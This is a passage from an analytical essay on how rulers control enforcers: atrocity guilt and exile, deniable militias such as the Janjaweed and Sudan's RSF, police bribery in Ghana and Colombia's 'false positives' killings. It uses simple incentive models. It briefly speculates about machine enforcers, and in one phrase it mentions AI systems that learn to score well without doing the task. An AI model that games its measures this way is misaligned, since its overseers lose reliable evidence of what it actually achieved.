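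An early draft, *The Price of Justice* (2014), counts a ruler as culpable once state forces under him have intentionally killed at least 1,000 noncombatants in a sustained campaign. It uses data from 1960 to 2010 to compare culpable rulers with others, adjusting for the intensity of any civil war, attempts at revolution, democracy and closeness to the West. The estimate for the years from 1998 is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 98 per cent lower odds of exile for culpable rulers.

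The fear could arise from cases like that of Charles Taylor of Liberia, who gave up power in 2003 in return for refuge in Nigeria. Nigeria's president had promised not to surrender him, but Nigeria handed him over in 2006 under American pressure, and an international court sentenced him to 50 years in prison. In 2011 Muammar Gaddafi of Libya had offers of refuge from several countries but kept fighting until he was killed.

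Michael Gilligan used a formal model to argue that the International Criminal Court would not prolong the rule of brutal dictators. In his model, a country loses nothing by sheltering a fugitive, but Nigeria's experience suggests that it can lose a good deal.

A protector that can ignore Western pressure makes exile safe again. In *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (2018), a summary for general readers, Krcmaric listed Assad among the rulers who preferred to cling to power rather than go into exile. Six years later he flew to Moscow. A Syrian court could only sentence him to death in his absence, as AFP reported in *Syria sentences Bashar al-Assad to death in absentia over atrocities* (2026).

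The threat of prosecution also seems to have prevented some crimes. Krcmaric's dissertation, *The Justice Dilemma* (2015), found that civil wars under culpable rulers have lasted longer since 1998, but also that rulers have become about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities. A ruler has a reason not to order a massacre if he expects it to prevent him from retiring safely. If enforcers reason the same way, those who foresee that atrocities would bind them to the ruler should leave before committing any.

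### Whether enforcers behave like rulers

Ordinary enforcers are much less likely to be prosecuted than their rulers. *Syria* (Alzoubi, 2026) reports that Syrian courts have charged several dozen people with serious crimes since Assad fell, some for acts committed after his fall. According to the European Union's asylum agency, the EUAA, between 50,000 and 70,000 of his soldiers handed in their weapons in the first weeks alone. As a rough illustration, if 60 men in 60,000 faced charges, *p* would be 0.1 per cent, and the expected punishment in the earlier example would fall from 20 to 0.1, which is too little to bind anyone to the ruler.

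Former soldiers still had reason to be afraid, because people could take revenge on them outside the courts. EUAA's *Former soldiers and security personnel* reports that many of them thought the clearance process might be a trap, and that identity cards showing a man's old job exposed him to detention. In March 2025 fighters on the new government's side killed large numbers of Alawites, Assad's religious minority, most of them civilians. People who expect revenge against their whole community have reason to defend the regime even if they have committed no crime, so a ruler may not need atrocities to bind them to him.

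Complicity in atrocities is likely to bind senior officers most, because they are too well known to hide and seldom important enough for a foreign government to protect. *Can Syria bring Assad-era fugitives to justice without compromising due process?* (Arab News, 2026) reports that Lebanon extradited a former member of Assad's military leadership to Damascus in August 2026, its first such extradition. How strongly complicity binds these officers may also depend heavily on whether they expect to keep any power after the ruler goes. *Human rights prosecutions and autocratic survival* (Escribà-Folch and Wright, 2015) found that dictatorships built around one man were less likely to become democratic when neighbouring countries prosecuted human rights abusers. It found no such effect in other dictatorships, where the ruler's supporters can better protect their interests after he goes.

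### Guilty men who left

Guilt does not reliably bind senior officers to a ruler. In December 2024, Assad's best-trained loyalists could probably have held Damascus for a while, but they defended neither the city nor the Alawite coast. Sayigh thinks the commanders still in the capital on the last day may have told Assad that they would not fight and advised him to go. The comparison may explain why they did not fight. Years of falling pay had reduced *W*, and once Assad's allies failed to save Aleppo, *f* was close to its maximum for anyone who stayed to the end, so a guilty officer's best chance by then was to disappear.

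The rebels declared their amnesty only after they had entered Damascus, so it cannot explain the collapse. But the response to it does show how little bound ordinary soldiers to the old government. Chaon (2024), in *'We're all Syrians'*, interviewed Kamal Merhej, who had served for nine years and was happy to register and be back in his home city of Latakia, in the Alawite heartland. "I don't like the army," he said. In Damascus hundreds of men queued to clear their names, and one told reporters that "we were not behind any bloodshed", according to Africanews' *Former Syrian soldiers apply for amnesty from interim government* (2024). Because the amnesty excluded anyone who had taken part in massacres or war crimes, all of these men had reason to deny involvement, and those guilty of the worst crimes had reason not to come. Despite this exclusion, the new authorities took back some senior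 officials whom the EUAA links to serious wartime abuses.

In April 1945, with the war lost, Himmler also tried to abandon Hitler, offering through a Swedish intermediary to surrender to the Western Allies. He had more to fear from them than almost anyone in Germany, but his prospects were even worse if he stayed with Hitler.

In Myanmar the opposition made it safer for soldiers to desert. After the coup of February 2021, many people saw soldiers as perpetrators, and some who wanted to desert feared that the public would reject them. New Mandala's *Defection and revolution in Myanmar* describes how two captains who had deserted, together with an ethnic armed group, persuaded the opposition to welcome deserters as heroes and as victims of the army. The opposition's shadow government promised them protection and monthly allowances, and from April 2022 it paid cash to those who brought equipment.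 The army tried to make desertion seem more dangerous, without adding to soldiers' guilt, by sentencing defectors in hiding to death and spreading messages suggesting that resistance forces were killing them.

By May 2024 about 4,000 soldiers and 10,000 police officers had joined the opposition. The soldiers were little more than 1 per cent of an army that Burma Studies Group's *Event* (2022) put at 300,000 to 350,000, though many more deserted or surrendered without changing sides. The early defectors mostly left because they refused to take part in violence against civilians. Those who left later were more often exhausted or afraid of dying in battle. Some in the opposition doubt whether to accept men who stayed for years, particularly any who committed atrocities. If the opposition turns such men away, soldiers still in the army who share their guilt will have more reason to stay.

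### Loyalty that machines would not need

Guilt for atrocities seems to bind enforcers to the ruler best while the regime looks secure, and to fail when he most needs them. It may still be useful to him because it can discourage the first few desertions that would make the regime look weak. He therefore has a reason to tolerate abuses, or even order them, despite the backlash they cause.

A ruler who used armed drones or other machine enforcers would have no reason to order atrocities to bind them to him. Fear of punishment under the next government can't make a machine more loyal, so a massacre would bring him the backlash without that benefit. This is an inference, since no ruler has yet replaced enough of his men with machines to test it. He would also still depend on the people who operate and repair the machines, and he might want them to be guilty. It could be easier to implicate a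 few hundred operators than a whole army, especially if the system recorded who had approved each attack.

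## Militias whose abuses the ruler can deny

Some rulers want enforcers they can disown. Pro-government militias can serve this purpose because they side with the government but are outside its regular forces, or only loosely part of them. One such militia was the Janjaweed, armed gangs that attacked civilians during the war that began in Darfur, in western Sudan, in 2003. Press reports alleged that government helicopters were dropping supplies for them in remote places, while the government said it was disarming them. Carey, Colaresi and Mitchell note in *Governments, Informal Links to Militias, and Accountability* (2015) that Janjaweed commanders later described how the government had sponsored them.

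### Why rulers use militias

A briefing by IDOS (2016), a German development institute, gives four reasons why governments use militias. Militiamen cost less than soldiers to recruit, train, arm and maintain. They often come from the area, so they know who the insurgents are. They can move faster because they have no strict chain of command, and the ruler can deny responsibility for what they do. The practical advantages can be reason enough without deniability. The United States openly trained and armed the Awakening groups in Iraq and the Afghan Local Police. PeaceLab's *The promises and perils of pro-government militias in armed conflicts* (2021) describes this as a key part of US strategy in both wars. But local militiamen also have enemies in the area, so they may be no more honest about who the insurgents are than a neighbour making a denunciation.

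Deniability may have mattered in Nigeria. The World's *Outsourced force* (2022) summarises a study by Lora DiBlasi, who argues that governments create militias in response to public criticism of their human rights record. Amnesty International criticised Nigeria 35 times between 1996 and 1998. In 1999 the Bakassi Boys and another pro-government militia appeared, and they executed, mutilated and tortured people. The Bakassi Boys took orders directly from the government and were separate from it only in name and status. The timing fits DiBlasi's argument, but Nigeria also moved from military to civilian rule in 1999, which could have encouraged militias for other reasons.

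### How much control to keep

A ruler who wants to disown a militia has to keep some distance from it, because orders, salaries and inspections leave witnesses and records. The greater the distance, the more freely its members can loot and rape for their own purposes. Let *c* be his control over the militia, from 0 to 1. Unwanted abuse costs him *A*(1 − *c*) in backlash. He also pays a penalty *P*, such as lost foreign aid, if outsiders prove that he is responsible, and suppose the chance of this is *c*². His total cost is

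*A*(1 − *c*) + *Pc*²,

which is lowest when *c* = *A*/(2*P*).

Outsiders may also trace the militia to him however little he controls it, perhaps because someone films a supply flight. If the chance of this is *t*, his best level of control becomes *A*/(2*P*(1 − *t*)), up to a maximum of 1. In the table, *A* is 40.

| | *P* | *t* | Best control | Unwanted abuse remaining | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
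| Starting point | 100 | 0 | 0.2 | 80% | 36 |
| Heavier penalty | 200 | 0 | 0.1 | 90% | 38 |
| Better tracing | 100 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 82 |

Doubling the penalty increases the unwanted abuse, because the ruler loosens his control over the militia to protect himself. Better tracing reduces the abuse, because keeping his distance from the militia protects him less. If the militia is worth 50 to him, he will keep it under the doubled penalty but give it up under better tracing. These numbers are invented, and a much heavier penalty might persuade a real ruler to do without the violence altogether.

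### Where informal links are common

Carey and colleagues tested whether rulers use militias to avoid blame. They defined an informal link as one in which a government works with a militia without officially acknowledging it. Their data include 218 such links in more than 60 countries between 1981 and 2007, and 42 per cent of the observations with a link came from years without armed conflict.

The researchers reasoned that a ruler gains most from a militia when he expects to be punished for open repression but able to hide his link to the militia. After donors pressed Kenya's President Daniel arap Moi to legalise opposition parties in 1991, his government relied on hit squads and party youth wings to attack its critics.

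The main analysis uses 3,270 observations, each for one country in one year, and adjusts for protest, armed conflict, income and population. Weak democracies were three times as likely as strong autocracies to have an informal link, and 1.4 times as likely as strong democracies. Links were also more common in countries that depended on aid from democracies, especially where the nearest democracy was far away and donors presumably found it harder to see what was happening. For a country with civil violence, the model gives these probabilities of a link:

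| | No aid from democracies | Much aid from democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Next to a democracy | 20% | 40% |
| More than 1,500 km from one | 30% | Over 80% |

The last figure is imprecise, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 50 to 90 per cent. Aid from autocracies had the opposite association, which is the best evidence that donors' attitude to repression matters and not just their money. Adding these factors also improved predictions for 2002 to 2005 from a model fitted to earlier years. This test was fairly easy, though, because a country with a militia in 2001 probably still had one in 2002, along with much the same government and donors.

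A more serious problem is that the data include only links that someone discovered. Journalists usually work more freely in a weak democracy than in a strong autocracy, so some of the difference between the two may come from reporting. Donors may also send more aid to governments that face a rebellion and would arm militias even without the aid.

Mitchell, Carey and Butler (2014) found in *The Impact of Pro-Government Militias on Human Rights Violations* that the presence of a pro-government militia raised the risk of repression and affected which kinds of abuse occurred, using worldwide data for 1982 to 2007. They offer two explanations. One is that militias are harder to control and train, and their members may have private reasons for violence. The other is that militias let a government use violence while escaping the blame. A higher total of abuse is consistent with both explanations,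 though the ruler wants the extra abuse only under the second. Governments in serious trouble may also both recruit militias and repress more, which would make the militias' effect look larger than it is.

### Whether governments delegate rape

Cohen and Nordås studied reports of sexual violence from armed conflicts between 1989 and 2009, and found that reported sexual violence by the state's forces increased in the years after the first such reports about a militia. If governments left the most shameful violence to militias, their own forces should have committed less of it once a militia had started. Some of the increase may reflect better monitoring, because people investigating a militia's crimes can also discover the army's.

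Cohen and Nordås (2012) found in *Sexual Violence by Militias in African Conflicts* that only 30 per cent of militias in these conflicts committed sexual violence, and that where they did, there were reports against the state too. Reported levels were higher among militias that recruited children, which fits Cohen's theory that rape bonds frightened recruits, and among those that the state had trained. The training result weakens the case that loose control causes militia rape, since a government that trains a militia has at least had a chance to discipline it. However, governments may train the militias they plan to use most, which could also explain the higher levels.

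*Governments Don't Outsource Atrocities to Militias. Here's What Really Happens* (Stanton, Nordås and Cohen, 2016) concludes that the evidence does not support the idea of outsourcing. Carey and colleagues reply that their theory never predicted that regular forces would stop committing abuses. They argue that governments collude with militias so that outsiders cannot tell who was responsible. In 2011, for example, Syria's government recruited men from its prisons into the Shabiha militia so that it could blame them for atrocities, but its regular forces also continued to commit abuses.

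The results rule out a ruler who keeps his own army from committing abuses by sending a militia instead. They do not rule out a ruler who uses a militia to confuse outsiders, but that claim is harder to test because it is compatible with more violence by both forces. A better test would be whether donors and courts punish a government less for the same amount of violence when a militia has taken part. Rape may also be a poor example, because if soldiers and militiamen mostly rape for their own reasons, it is not a task the ruler would delegate.

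### From the Janjaweed to the Rapid Support Forces

In mid-2013 Sudanese President Omar al-Bashir's government created the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), under the intelligence service, to defeat the country's rebels. According to Global Issues' *Report Accuses Sudan’s ‘Merciless Men’ Going on a Rampage in Darfur* (2015), most members were Darfuris recruited by Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, a former Janjaweed militia leader.

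The RSF caused trouble for the government almost at once. Dabanga's *Background* reports that many of the force's first recruits, about 6,000 in total, were based near El Obeid, the capital of North Kordofan, from the end of 2013. They assaulted the city's residents and had to leave for Darfur in February 2014. Their local knowledge would have been little use in El Obeid, which is far from most of the recruits' homes. The government moved the force instead of disbanding it, which suggests that it objected mainly to where the abuse took place.

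In Darfur the RSF led two campaigns in 2014 and 2015, with army support in the air and on the ground. Human Rights Watch's *Men With No Mercy* (2015) found that most of the reported abuses took place where rebels had never been or had already left. The RSF even attacked Golo, a town firmly under government control, and raped scores of women and girls there and in a neighbouring village. Four of five defectors from government forces said that officers had ordered atrocities. The sample is small, and defectors have reason to say they were following orders. In Human Rights Watch's *Witness* (2015), one of them, who had joined the RSF at 17, recalled commanders saying that the women of one village "belonged to us". Such an order also lets each man pursue his own aims.

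Fighters took livestock, which made up much of a family's wealth, and killed people who refused to give it up. The prospect of loot probably attracted recruits, as it does where plunder replaces pay, but their expectations when they joined are harder to document than the looting itself.

Once the RSF was an official force, Bashir could hardly deny his connection with it. He may have thought he had little left to protect, since the International Criminal Court had already issued two warrants for his arrest over Darfur. He also wanted the RSF as a counterweight to the army, but in April 2019 the two forces removed him together. In 2021 they seized power from a government that included civilians. They then disagreed over how soon the RSF should merge into the army and who would command it, and in April 2023 they went to war with each other. By then Hemedti had income from gold mines, so the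 state could not control the RSF by cutting off its pay.

### The war in late 2026

The war has killed nearly 60,000 people by one count, and aid groups think the true number could be much higher. The worst known massacre followed an 18-month siege of El Fasher, the army's last stronghold in Darfur, which the RSF captured on 26 and 27 October 2025. The UN Fact-Finding Mission for the Sudan (2026), which interviewed 320 victims and witnesses, found that the RSF intended to destroy the Zaghawa and Fur communities in whole or in part. Survivors reported looting as well as killing and rape, so fighters may have profited from a campaign their leaders planned for other reasons.

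In June 2026 the UN Human Rights Office reported 546 verified incidents of sexual violence since the war began. The office attributed about 87 per cent of them to the RSF and its allies, according to Arab News' *UN finds Rapid Support Forces and its allies committed almost 90% of* (2026). The government has used such findings to distance itself from the force it created. When the UN mission said in September that both sides may have committed war crimes, the government objected to being equated with the RSF, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026).

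By November the RSF was losing senior commanders almost every week. They were joining the army under an amnesty and bringing hundreds of fighters with them, according to ABC News' *Tide shifts in Sudan’s war as commanders defect from a notorious militia* (2026). The director of the RSF's counterintelligence department also defected. Cameron Hudson, a former American official, said the commanders were leaving because the RSF is largely a tribal alliance held together by money. Another commander who left in October accused Hemedti of concentrating power among relatives.

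On 25 November, Hendawi (2026) reported in *Sudan war grinds on with RSF seeking to stretch SAF's resources thin* that the RSF was gaining ground in the south-east while the army advanced slowly in the west. The amnesty weakens the RSF, but many Sudanese fear that it will also protect commanders from prosecution. The army is once again taking in armed men with their own leaders, which is roughly how the RSF began.

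### Who has to believe the denial

Phones and satellites have made it much harder to deny that an atrocity took place. The UN mission verified 25 videos in its inquiry into El Fasher, and researchers at Yale University used satellite images to trace more than 31 kilometres of earthen walls that the RSF had built around the city to trap people inside. But a picture of a burned village rarely shows who gave the order or paid the men. Investigators usually need defectors, financial records or intercepted messages to establish that.

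Courts require the most proof, so a denial that eventually fails can still protect a ruler for the rest of his career. In 2013 a UN tribunal acquitted two Serbian security officials, Jovica Stanišić and Franko Simatović, over crimes by militias in the wars in Croatia and Bosnia. The judges accepted that the two had aided the groups, but did not find it proved "beyond reasonable doubt" that they had planned or ordered the crimes. Both were convicted at a retrial in 2021, and appeal judges widened the convictions in 2023, some three decades after the crimes. The International Criminal Court convicted a Janjaweed leader, Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, in October 2025, more than 20 years after the attacks. Bashir had still not appeared before the court.

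Foreign governments need much less proof to act, but they may not want to. Carey and colleagues note that a donor with strategic reasons to support a repressive ally can use the ally's poor control over its militias as an excuse. The excuse has to be respectable enough for the donor to repeat, even if few people believe it. A ruler might blame a faulty machine in the same way. Nordås (2015) concludes in *Civilian Targeting by Militias* that states often control militias they claim they cannot.

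Foreign sponsors can also deny responsibility for a militia's abuses. According to Reuters' *Foreign support, drones fuel Sudan war and possible war crimes* (2026), the UN mission found that foreign weapons, fighters and supply networks were helping to sustain Sudan's war. UN experts and others describe the United Arab Emirates as a powerful ally of the RSF. The Emirates denies giving military aid, and it could lose trade and alliances if other governments decide to act on the evidence.

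Victims are the least likely to believe a ruler's denials. Villagers in Darfur who saw the army supporting the RSF knew without a court ruling that the militia was on the government's side. Using a militia may therefore spare a ruler some foreign penalties, but he may lose as much local support as if he had used his own soldiers, or more if the militia is less disciplined.

IDOS recommends that donors hold governments responsible for violence by their militias as well as by their regular forces. If donors did this consistently, a ruler would gain nothing from distancing himself from the militias and would have a reason to control them more tightly. Donors would also sometimes punish a weak government for violence it could not prevent.

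## What it costs to restrain enforcers

A ruler who wants tighter control over his forces has to change what each man stands to gain and lose. Take an officer who could collect $100 a month in bribes. Let *g* be this gain, *p* the chance in any month that someone catches and punishes him, and *L* what he would then lose. He refrains if

*pL* > *g*.

The loss must exceed $2,000 if the chance of being caught is 5 per cent, but only $500 if the chance is 20 per cent.

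The ruler can make punishment harsher or more likely. A severe law costs little to write, while detection takes investigators, witnesses and courts, but harsher penalties give officers more reason to bribe investigators. An officer who faces a $2,000 loss would pay an investigator almost that much to ignore the offence. If the two settle on $500, a 5 per cent monthly chance of being caught costs the officer only $25 a month on average, and he carries on. A harsher penalty also lets the investigator demand a larger bribe.

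### Pay and detection

Rulers have often raised pay to make their officials more honest. In the 1070s the Chinese chief minister Wang Anshi raised officials' salaries to prevent embezzlement. Higher pay can work because a dismissed officer loses it, which raises *L*. Suppose an officer could earn $110 a month elsewhere and takes into account the difference in pay over the next 40 months. If the police pay him $150 a month, dismissal costs him 40 × $40, or $1,600. If the ruler doubles his pay to $300, dismissal costs him $7,600. The table shows what bribe-taking costs him per month on average. He stops only if that figure is above $100.

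| Monthly chance of dismissal | Pay of $150 | Pay of $300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $0 |
| 1% | $16 | $76 |
| 5% | $80 | $380 |
| 20% | $320 | $1,520 |

Doubling his pay stops him from taking bribes only in the 5 per cent row. At 1 per cent or less he takes bribes on either wage, and at 20 per cent he refuses them even without the raise. Where the raise works, it costs the ruler $150 a month to prevent $100 in bribes, so it is worthwhile only if the bribes do more damage than their face value.

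Ghana doubled its police officers' pay in July 2010, partly to reduce bribery on the roads, but did not step up enforcement. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang's *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?* uses records from 2,147 truck trips made from 2006 to 2012 between the Ghanaian port of Tema and Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. Drivers wrote down each stop, how long it took and what they paid. All the drivers had their papers in order, so the police had little excuse for demanding money.

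The study compared the change in police behaviour after the raise with the change among Ghanaian customs officers, who stopped the same trucks but got no such raise. A second comparison added officials in Burkina Faso. Relative to customs officers, the police spent 19 per cent longer on each stop and took bribes that were at least 25 per cent larger. They let 19 per cent of trucks go without paying, up from 10 per cent, but they also stopped trucks more often. The number of bribes per trip stayed about the same and the total cost to drivers rose.

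Police bribes had already been rising faster than customs bribes since 2008, so the raise may not have caused all of the increase. Drivers who had heard about the raise might also have exaggerated what the police took. But neither problem is a reason to think the raise reduced bribery.

The condition *pL* > *g* explains why bribery did not fall, since doubling a loss that officers hardly expect to suffer makes little difference. It does not explain why bribery rose. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang favour the idea that the raise increased the income officers thought they should have. Kofi, a taxi driver in Accra, suggested to them that better-paid policemen had become more important people and wanted incomes to match. Relatives may also have asked the officers for more money, or officers may have expected promotion to depend on what they collected. Commanders may also have demanded more from their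 men. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang model such a payment as a percentage of the bribes, which would make bribes less worth collecting, but a fixed weekly sum like the $50 in Goma would push officers to collect more.

Ghana is one case, and *Effects of Public Sector Wages on Corruption*, a World Bank paper, calls the evidence from other countries mixed. Why higher pay reduces corruption in some places is still an open question. Detection may explain some of the differences, because governments that raise pay sometimes also start dismissing people.

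### Colombia's rewards for enemy dead

Colombia's government offered rewards for good work in its war against left-wing guerrillas, and soldiers murdered civilians to collect them. Colombians call these killings "false positives", although the soldiers knew that their victims were harmless.

Álvaro Uribe became president of Colombia in August 2002 and greatly enlarged the armed forces. From about 2003, soldiers could earn leave, medals and promotion by killing guerrillas. *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) describes a secret army directive of November 2005 that added a schedule of payments. The money was meant for informants, but the directive did not exclude soldiers, and some of them received it. The directive capped the number of rewards for guerrilla leaders but not for ordinary fighters. No superior had to approve an operation beforehand,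 and soldiers could justify a killing with intelligence produced afterwards.

Soldiers abducted men or lured them to remote places, shot them, planted weapons on the bodies and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat. Some staged the scene carelessly. One victim's boots were on the wrong feet, and forensic tests showed that nobody had fired the guns found in some victims' hands. A soldier told a United Nations investigator that a kill earned his unit 15 days' leave, and that men tried to earn it before important holidays.

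A simplified version of the model that Acemoglu and colleagues use shows how the reward produced these murders. A unit chooses how much effort to put into fighting guerrillas, *T*, and into faking kills, *F*. The army pays *s* for each unit of success it recognises, and a share *α* of the fakes gets past the courts. If the cost of each kind of effort grows with its square, the unit maximises

*s*(*T* + *αF*) − (*T*² + *F*²)/2,

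which gives *T* = *s* and *F* = *αs*. With *s* at 10 and *α* at one half, the unit puts 10 into fighting and 5 into faking. Doubling the reward doubles both. If better courts then cut *α* to 0.1, faking falls from 10 to 2 while fighting stays at 20.

The model also helps distinguish murder from accident. If civilians died because fighting intensified, their deaths should rise and fall with guerrilla deaths. If soldiers were killing civilians and reporting them as guerrillas, civilian deaths should rise most where courts are weak and commanders have most to gain, without a matching rise in guerrilla deaths.

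The researchers tested this with records for 2000 to 2010 from CINEP, a Jesuit organisation that collects reports from the press and local clergy. The table gives average deaths per municipality per year.

| | Before 2003 | 2003–2008 | After 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians the army passed off as rebels | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.008 |
| Actual rebels killed | 1.267 | 0.868 | 0.185 |
| Civilians as a share of both | 2% | 19% | 4% |

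Murders of civilians rose more than ninefold while killings of rebels fell, partly because the guerrillas had withdrawn to remote areas. Murders of civilians rose more in municipalities with weaker courts and in those where colonels commanded more of the brigades. The armed forces had grown from about 160,000 to 430,000 within the decade, and the army didn't have enough generals to lead its new brigades. Colonels who led brigades had a particular reason to seek a high body count, because promotion to general is the hardest step in a Colombian officer's career.

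Acemoglu and colleagues do not claim that these comparisons prove causation. Colonels may have been worse than generals at supervising their men, or generals may have been better at hiding murders. The researchers reply that commanders in the known cases were encouraging the killings, and that CINEP's data did not come from the army. The timing also supports their explanation, since the differences between municipalities existed only while the rewards were in place.

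One brigade shows that commanders could either encourage killings or reduce them. A colonel who wanted his brigade to top the army's list of kills set targets and had men who missed them transferred. Another colonel serving under him later confessed to 57 murders. When a general took over the brigade, he investigated the reports and dismissed the second colonel. Reported killings fell from 181 to 60 a year.

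Uribe's government wanted a safer country, and counting dead guerrillas was a rough way to measure progress. The count became useless once soldiers' leave and promotion depended on it, because killing a farmer raised it as much as killing a guerrilla and was much less dangerous. Security did not noticeably improve in the municipalities under colonels, and the courts there got worse. Rewarding a measure can also corrupt it in much milder settings, as with the quotas of Kinshasa's traffic police or AI systems that learn to score well without doing the task.

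The economist Canice Prendergast, quoted by Acemoglu and colleagues, advises against performance pay where the same person "both diagnoses and cures the problem". Colombian soldiers had both roles, since they decided who was a guerrilla and then killed him. Rewarding captures would have been safer, because a prisoner can tell a judge that he is a farmer. The directive offered money for captures too, but one colonel reportedly told his men to talk to him about killings. In the Philippines, a policeman told Amnesty International that officers were paid nothing for arrests.

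### The tribunal's reckoning

The rewards ended after the press reported in 2008 that the army had abducted and murdered 22 men from Soacha, a town near Bogotá. The government rewrote the directive, removed senior officers and set up a special unit of prosecutors. Colombia's ordinary courts convicted many soldiers but were slow to prosecute officers. The Special Jurisdiction for Peace, a tribunal created under the 2016 peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas, was still naming those most responsible in 2026.

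In November 2026 the tribunal raised its count of victims between 1990 and 2016 from 7,837 to 7,961, according to El Espectador's *JEP eleva a 7.961 las víctimas de falsos positivos* (2026). CINEP had recorded only 1,513 between 1988 and 2011, so civilians probably made up well over 19 per cent of the "guerrillas" the army killed. The tribunal also named ten retired generals as among those most responsible for 2,702 killings between 2005 and 2008. Radio Santa Fe's *JEP identifica a 10 generales retirados del Ejército como máximos responsables* (2026) reports that they contributed to the killings from posts that included divisional commands, the army's top command and its inspectorate general. Ambitious colonels were therefore only part of the problem, and an inspectorate cannot restrain a force if the inspectorate's own leaders help the crime spread.

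The tribunal offers lighter penalties to men who confess. In the same month it sentenced five former soldiers over 35 victims in the town of Dabeiba, to penalties that Europa Press' *La JEP sentencia a cinco mandos del Ejército de Colombia* (2026) describes as restorative. In June it had ended the prosecution of 35 soldiers who told the truth and took part in restorative work with victims, according to El País' *JEP extingue la acción penal a 35 militares vinculados a falsos positivos* (2026). The tribunal lowers *L* to raise *p*, because a confession may expose the officers who gave the orders. In October a retired colonel who had commanded the La Popa battalion received a heavier penalty of six years and three months in a special detention facility, according to Radio Santa Fe's *JEP dicta sentencia contra excomandante del Batallón La Popa de Valledupar* (2026).

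Soldiers of that battalion had murdered civilians between 2002 and 2005. If an officer discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, a punishment 20 years away deters him only about 15 per cent as much as an immediate one. Even that punishment must have seemed unlikely at the time, since the UN investigator cited estimates that up to 98.5 per cent of alleged killings by the security forces went unpunished. A 1.5 per cent chance of punishment would deter a man from taking $100 only if he stood to lose more than $6,667. Montes Arias (2026) points out in *Las sentencias de la JEP quedaron listas* that the government that took office in 2026 must also decide whether to fund the tribunal's sentences.

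### The commander's dilemma

In *The Commander's Dilemma* (2018), the political scientist Amelia Hoover Green argues that a commander has to turn recruits into people who will kill when he tells them to, and then keep them from using violence he does not want. An army therefore cannot prevent abuses just by making its men less violent. Training that overcomes a recruit's reluctance to kill an enemy can also make it easier for him to kill a prisoner. Commanders have four main ways to manage this problem, and each has drawbacks.

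A force can screen out recruits who have violent records or join for loot, but it then has fewer soldiers, and a ruler who is losing a war may not be able to wait for better ones. Colombia's shortage of generals shows that expanding a force quickly can also weaken supervision by senior officers.

Training can teach soldiers what they are fighting for and whom they must not harm. Hoover Green emphasizes political education most, because a soldier who believes in a rule follows it when nobody is watching. She draws on the civil war in El Salvador, where the insurgents gave recruits a good deal of political education and committed a narrower range of abuses than the army did. But the insurgents also depended on civilians for food and shelter, and attracted many recruits who already shared their politics, so it is hard to say how much the education added. Political education can also promote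 atrocity, as in the SS, which taught its men a great deal about whom to kill.

Short courses in ethics may help a little. Ghana later gave one to some of its traffic police, and nearly two years afterwards those officers were less willing to behave unethically. But it is easier to change officers' willingness than their income, and officers whose superiors expect money from them still have to find it.

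A commander can punish only the abuses he learns about, and in a scattered counterinsurgency he may not learn of many. Punishment also depends on the officers between him and his soldiers. Lidow's *Violent Order* examines this problem in rebel groups in Liberia. Charles Taylor, then a rebel leader, regularly visited one of his commanders and gave him $15,000 or more in cash each time. The commander also expected a good position after the war. He taxed civilians instead of letting his men loot them, and he punished soldiers who misbehaved. A commander in a rival group got little from his leader and expected nothing later, so he and his men turned to diamonds and looting. Taylor's forces still committed severe abuses against some ethnic groups and in remote areas, so the money secured discipline only in some places. Governments have courts and payrolls that rebels lack, but a ruler who does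 not pay his officers is in much the same position as the rival group's leader.

Finally, a ruler can plant informers or a separate intelligence service inside his forces. This raises *p* without relying on officers to report themselves. But a soldier can then falsely denounce a sergeant he hates, and officers who know that someone is watching may avoid any decision that could look suspicious. The information also restrains soldiers only if the ruler acts on it, and Stalin let his army's mass rapes continue after his intelligence officers told him about them.

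### The laws of war as a way to watch one's own troops

Outsiders can help monitor soldiers. In *War is Governance*, Benvenisti and Cohen (2014) argue that states that want to destroy each other's armies still agree to limits on how they fight partly because they want help controlling their own soldiers. They accept that the usual explanations, morality and fear of retaliation, also matter.

Leaders can get outside help in restraining their soldiers in three ways. Enemy civilians, neutral governments and the Red Cross can point to a shared rule when soldiers break it, which alerts leaders who cannot patrol the battlefield themselves. Foreign courts can punish soldiers whom their own state finds hard to reach. And a government that has signed a treaty can tell a powerful general that it is bound to comply. Even a head of government may need outside information. In 1982 Israel's prime minister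 learned from an American envoy that his army had entered Beirut, after his defence minister and chief of staff had defied his orders.

If this account is right, strong armies should want such laws more than weak ones, because they expect to occupy foreign territory, where soldiers have more opportunities for abuse and the government has more to lose from it. Benvenisti and Cohen find that the stronger European powers did press for written rules in the late nineteenth century, while weaker states held back. They also cite data attributing most violations in wars between 1900 and 1991 to low-ranking soldiers. But strong states could have had other motives. Rules on occupation also set out what the occupied population must put up with, which makes occupation easier for the conqueror.

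Outsiders' reports of abuse help only a ruler who wants to hear them. Benvenisti and Cohen expect leaders to break the laws of war, or read them selectively, when their aims match their soldiers', as in a fight for survival. They also think states keep the penalties vague to avoid being punished. An enemy has reason to invent atrocities, and rulers often distrust human rights groups, so even an honest report may change nothing. Armies that can monitor their own soldiers electronically need outsiders less, and Benvenisti and Cohen suggest this is one reason modern armies have lost interest in developing the law further.

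### Trials during a retreat

Congo's military trials of early 2025 show how little a court can do once an army is falling apart. M23 rebels captured Goma in late January and advanced south towards Bukavu. Government soldiers fled ahead of them, and some killed, raped and robbed civilians on the way. In February a military court in Bukavu put dozens of soldiers on trial for these crimes and for fleeing the enemy, but M23 took the city within days.

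The threat of execution for desertion was severe, since Congo had lifted its moratorium on executions the year before. But a soldier at the front weighs that threat against the danger of staying. If he thinks he has a 10 per cent chance of dying in the next battle and a 2 per cent chance of a death sentence for running, he runs. Once he has run, he faces the worst penalty the court can impose, so looting a house adds little to his punishment. A ruler who wants deserters to leave civilians alone would have to punish desertion less severely than murder or rape, which might encourage more men to desert.

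Trials can still be worth holding, because they give victims some recognition and soldiers elsewhere may take note. But the court could try only soldiers the army had managed to catch.

### Political costs

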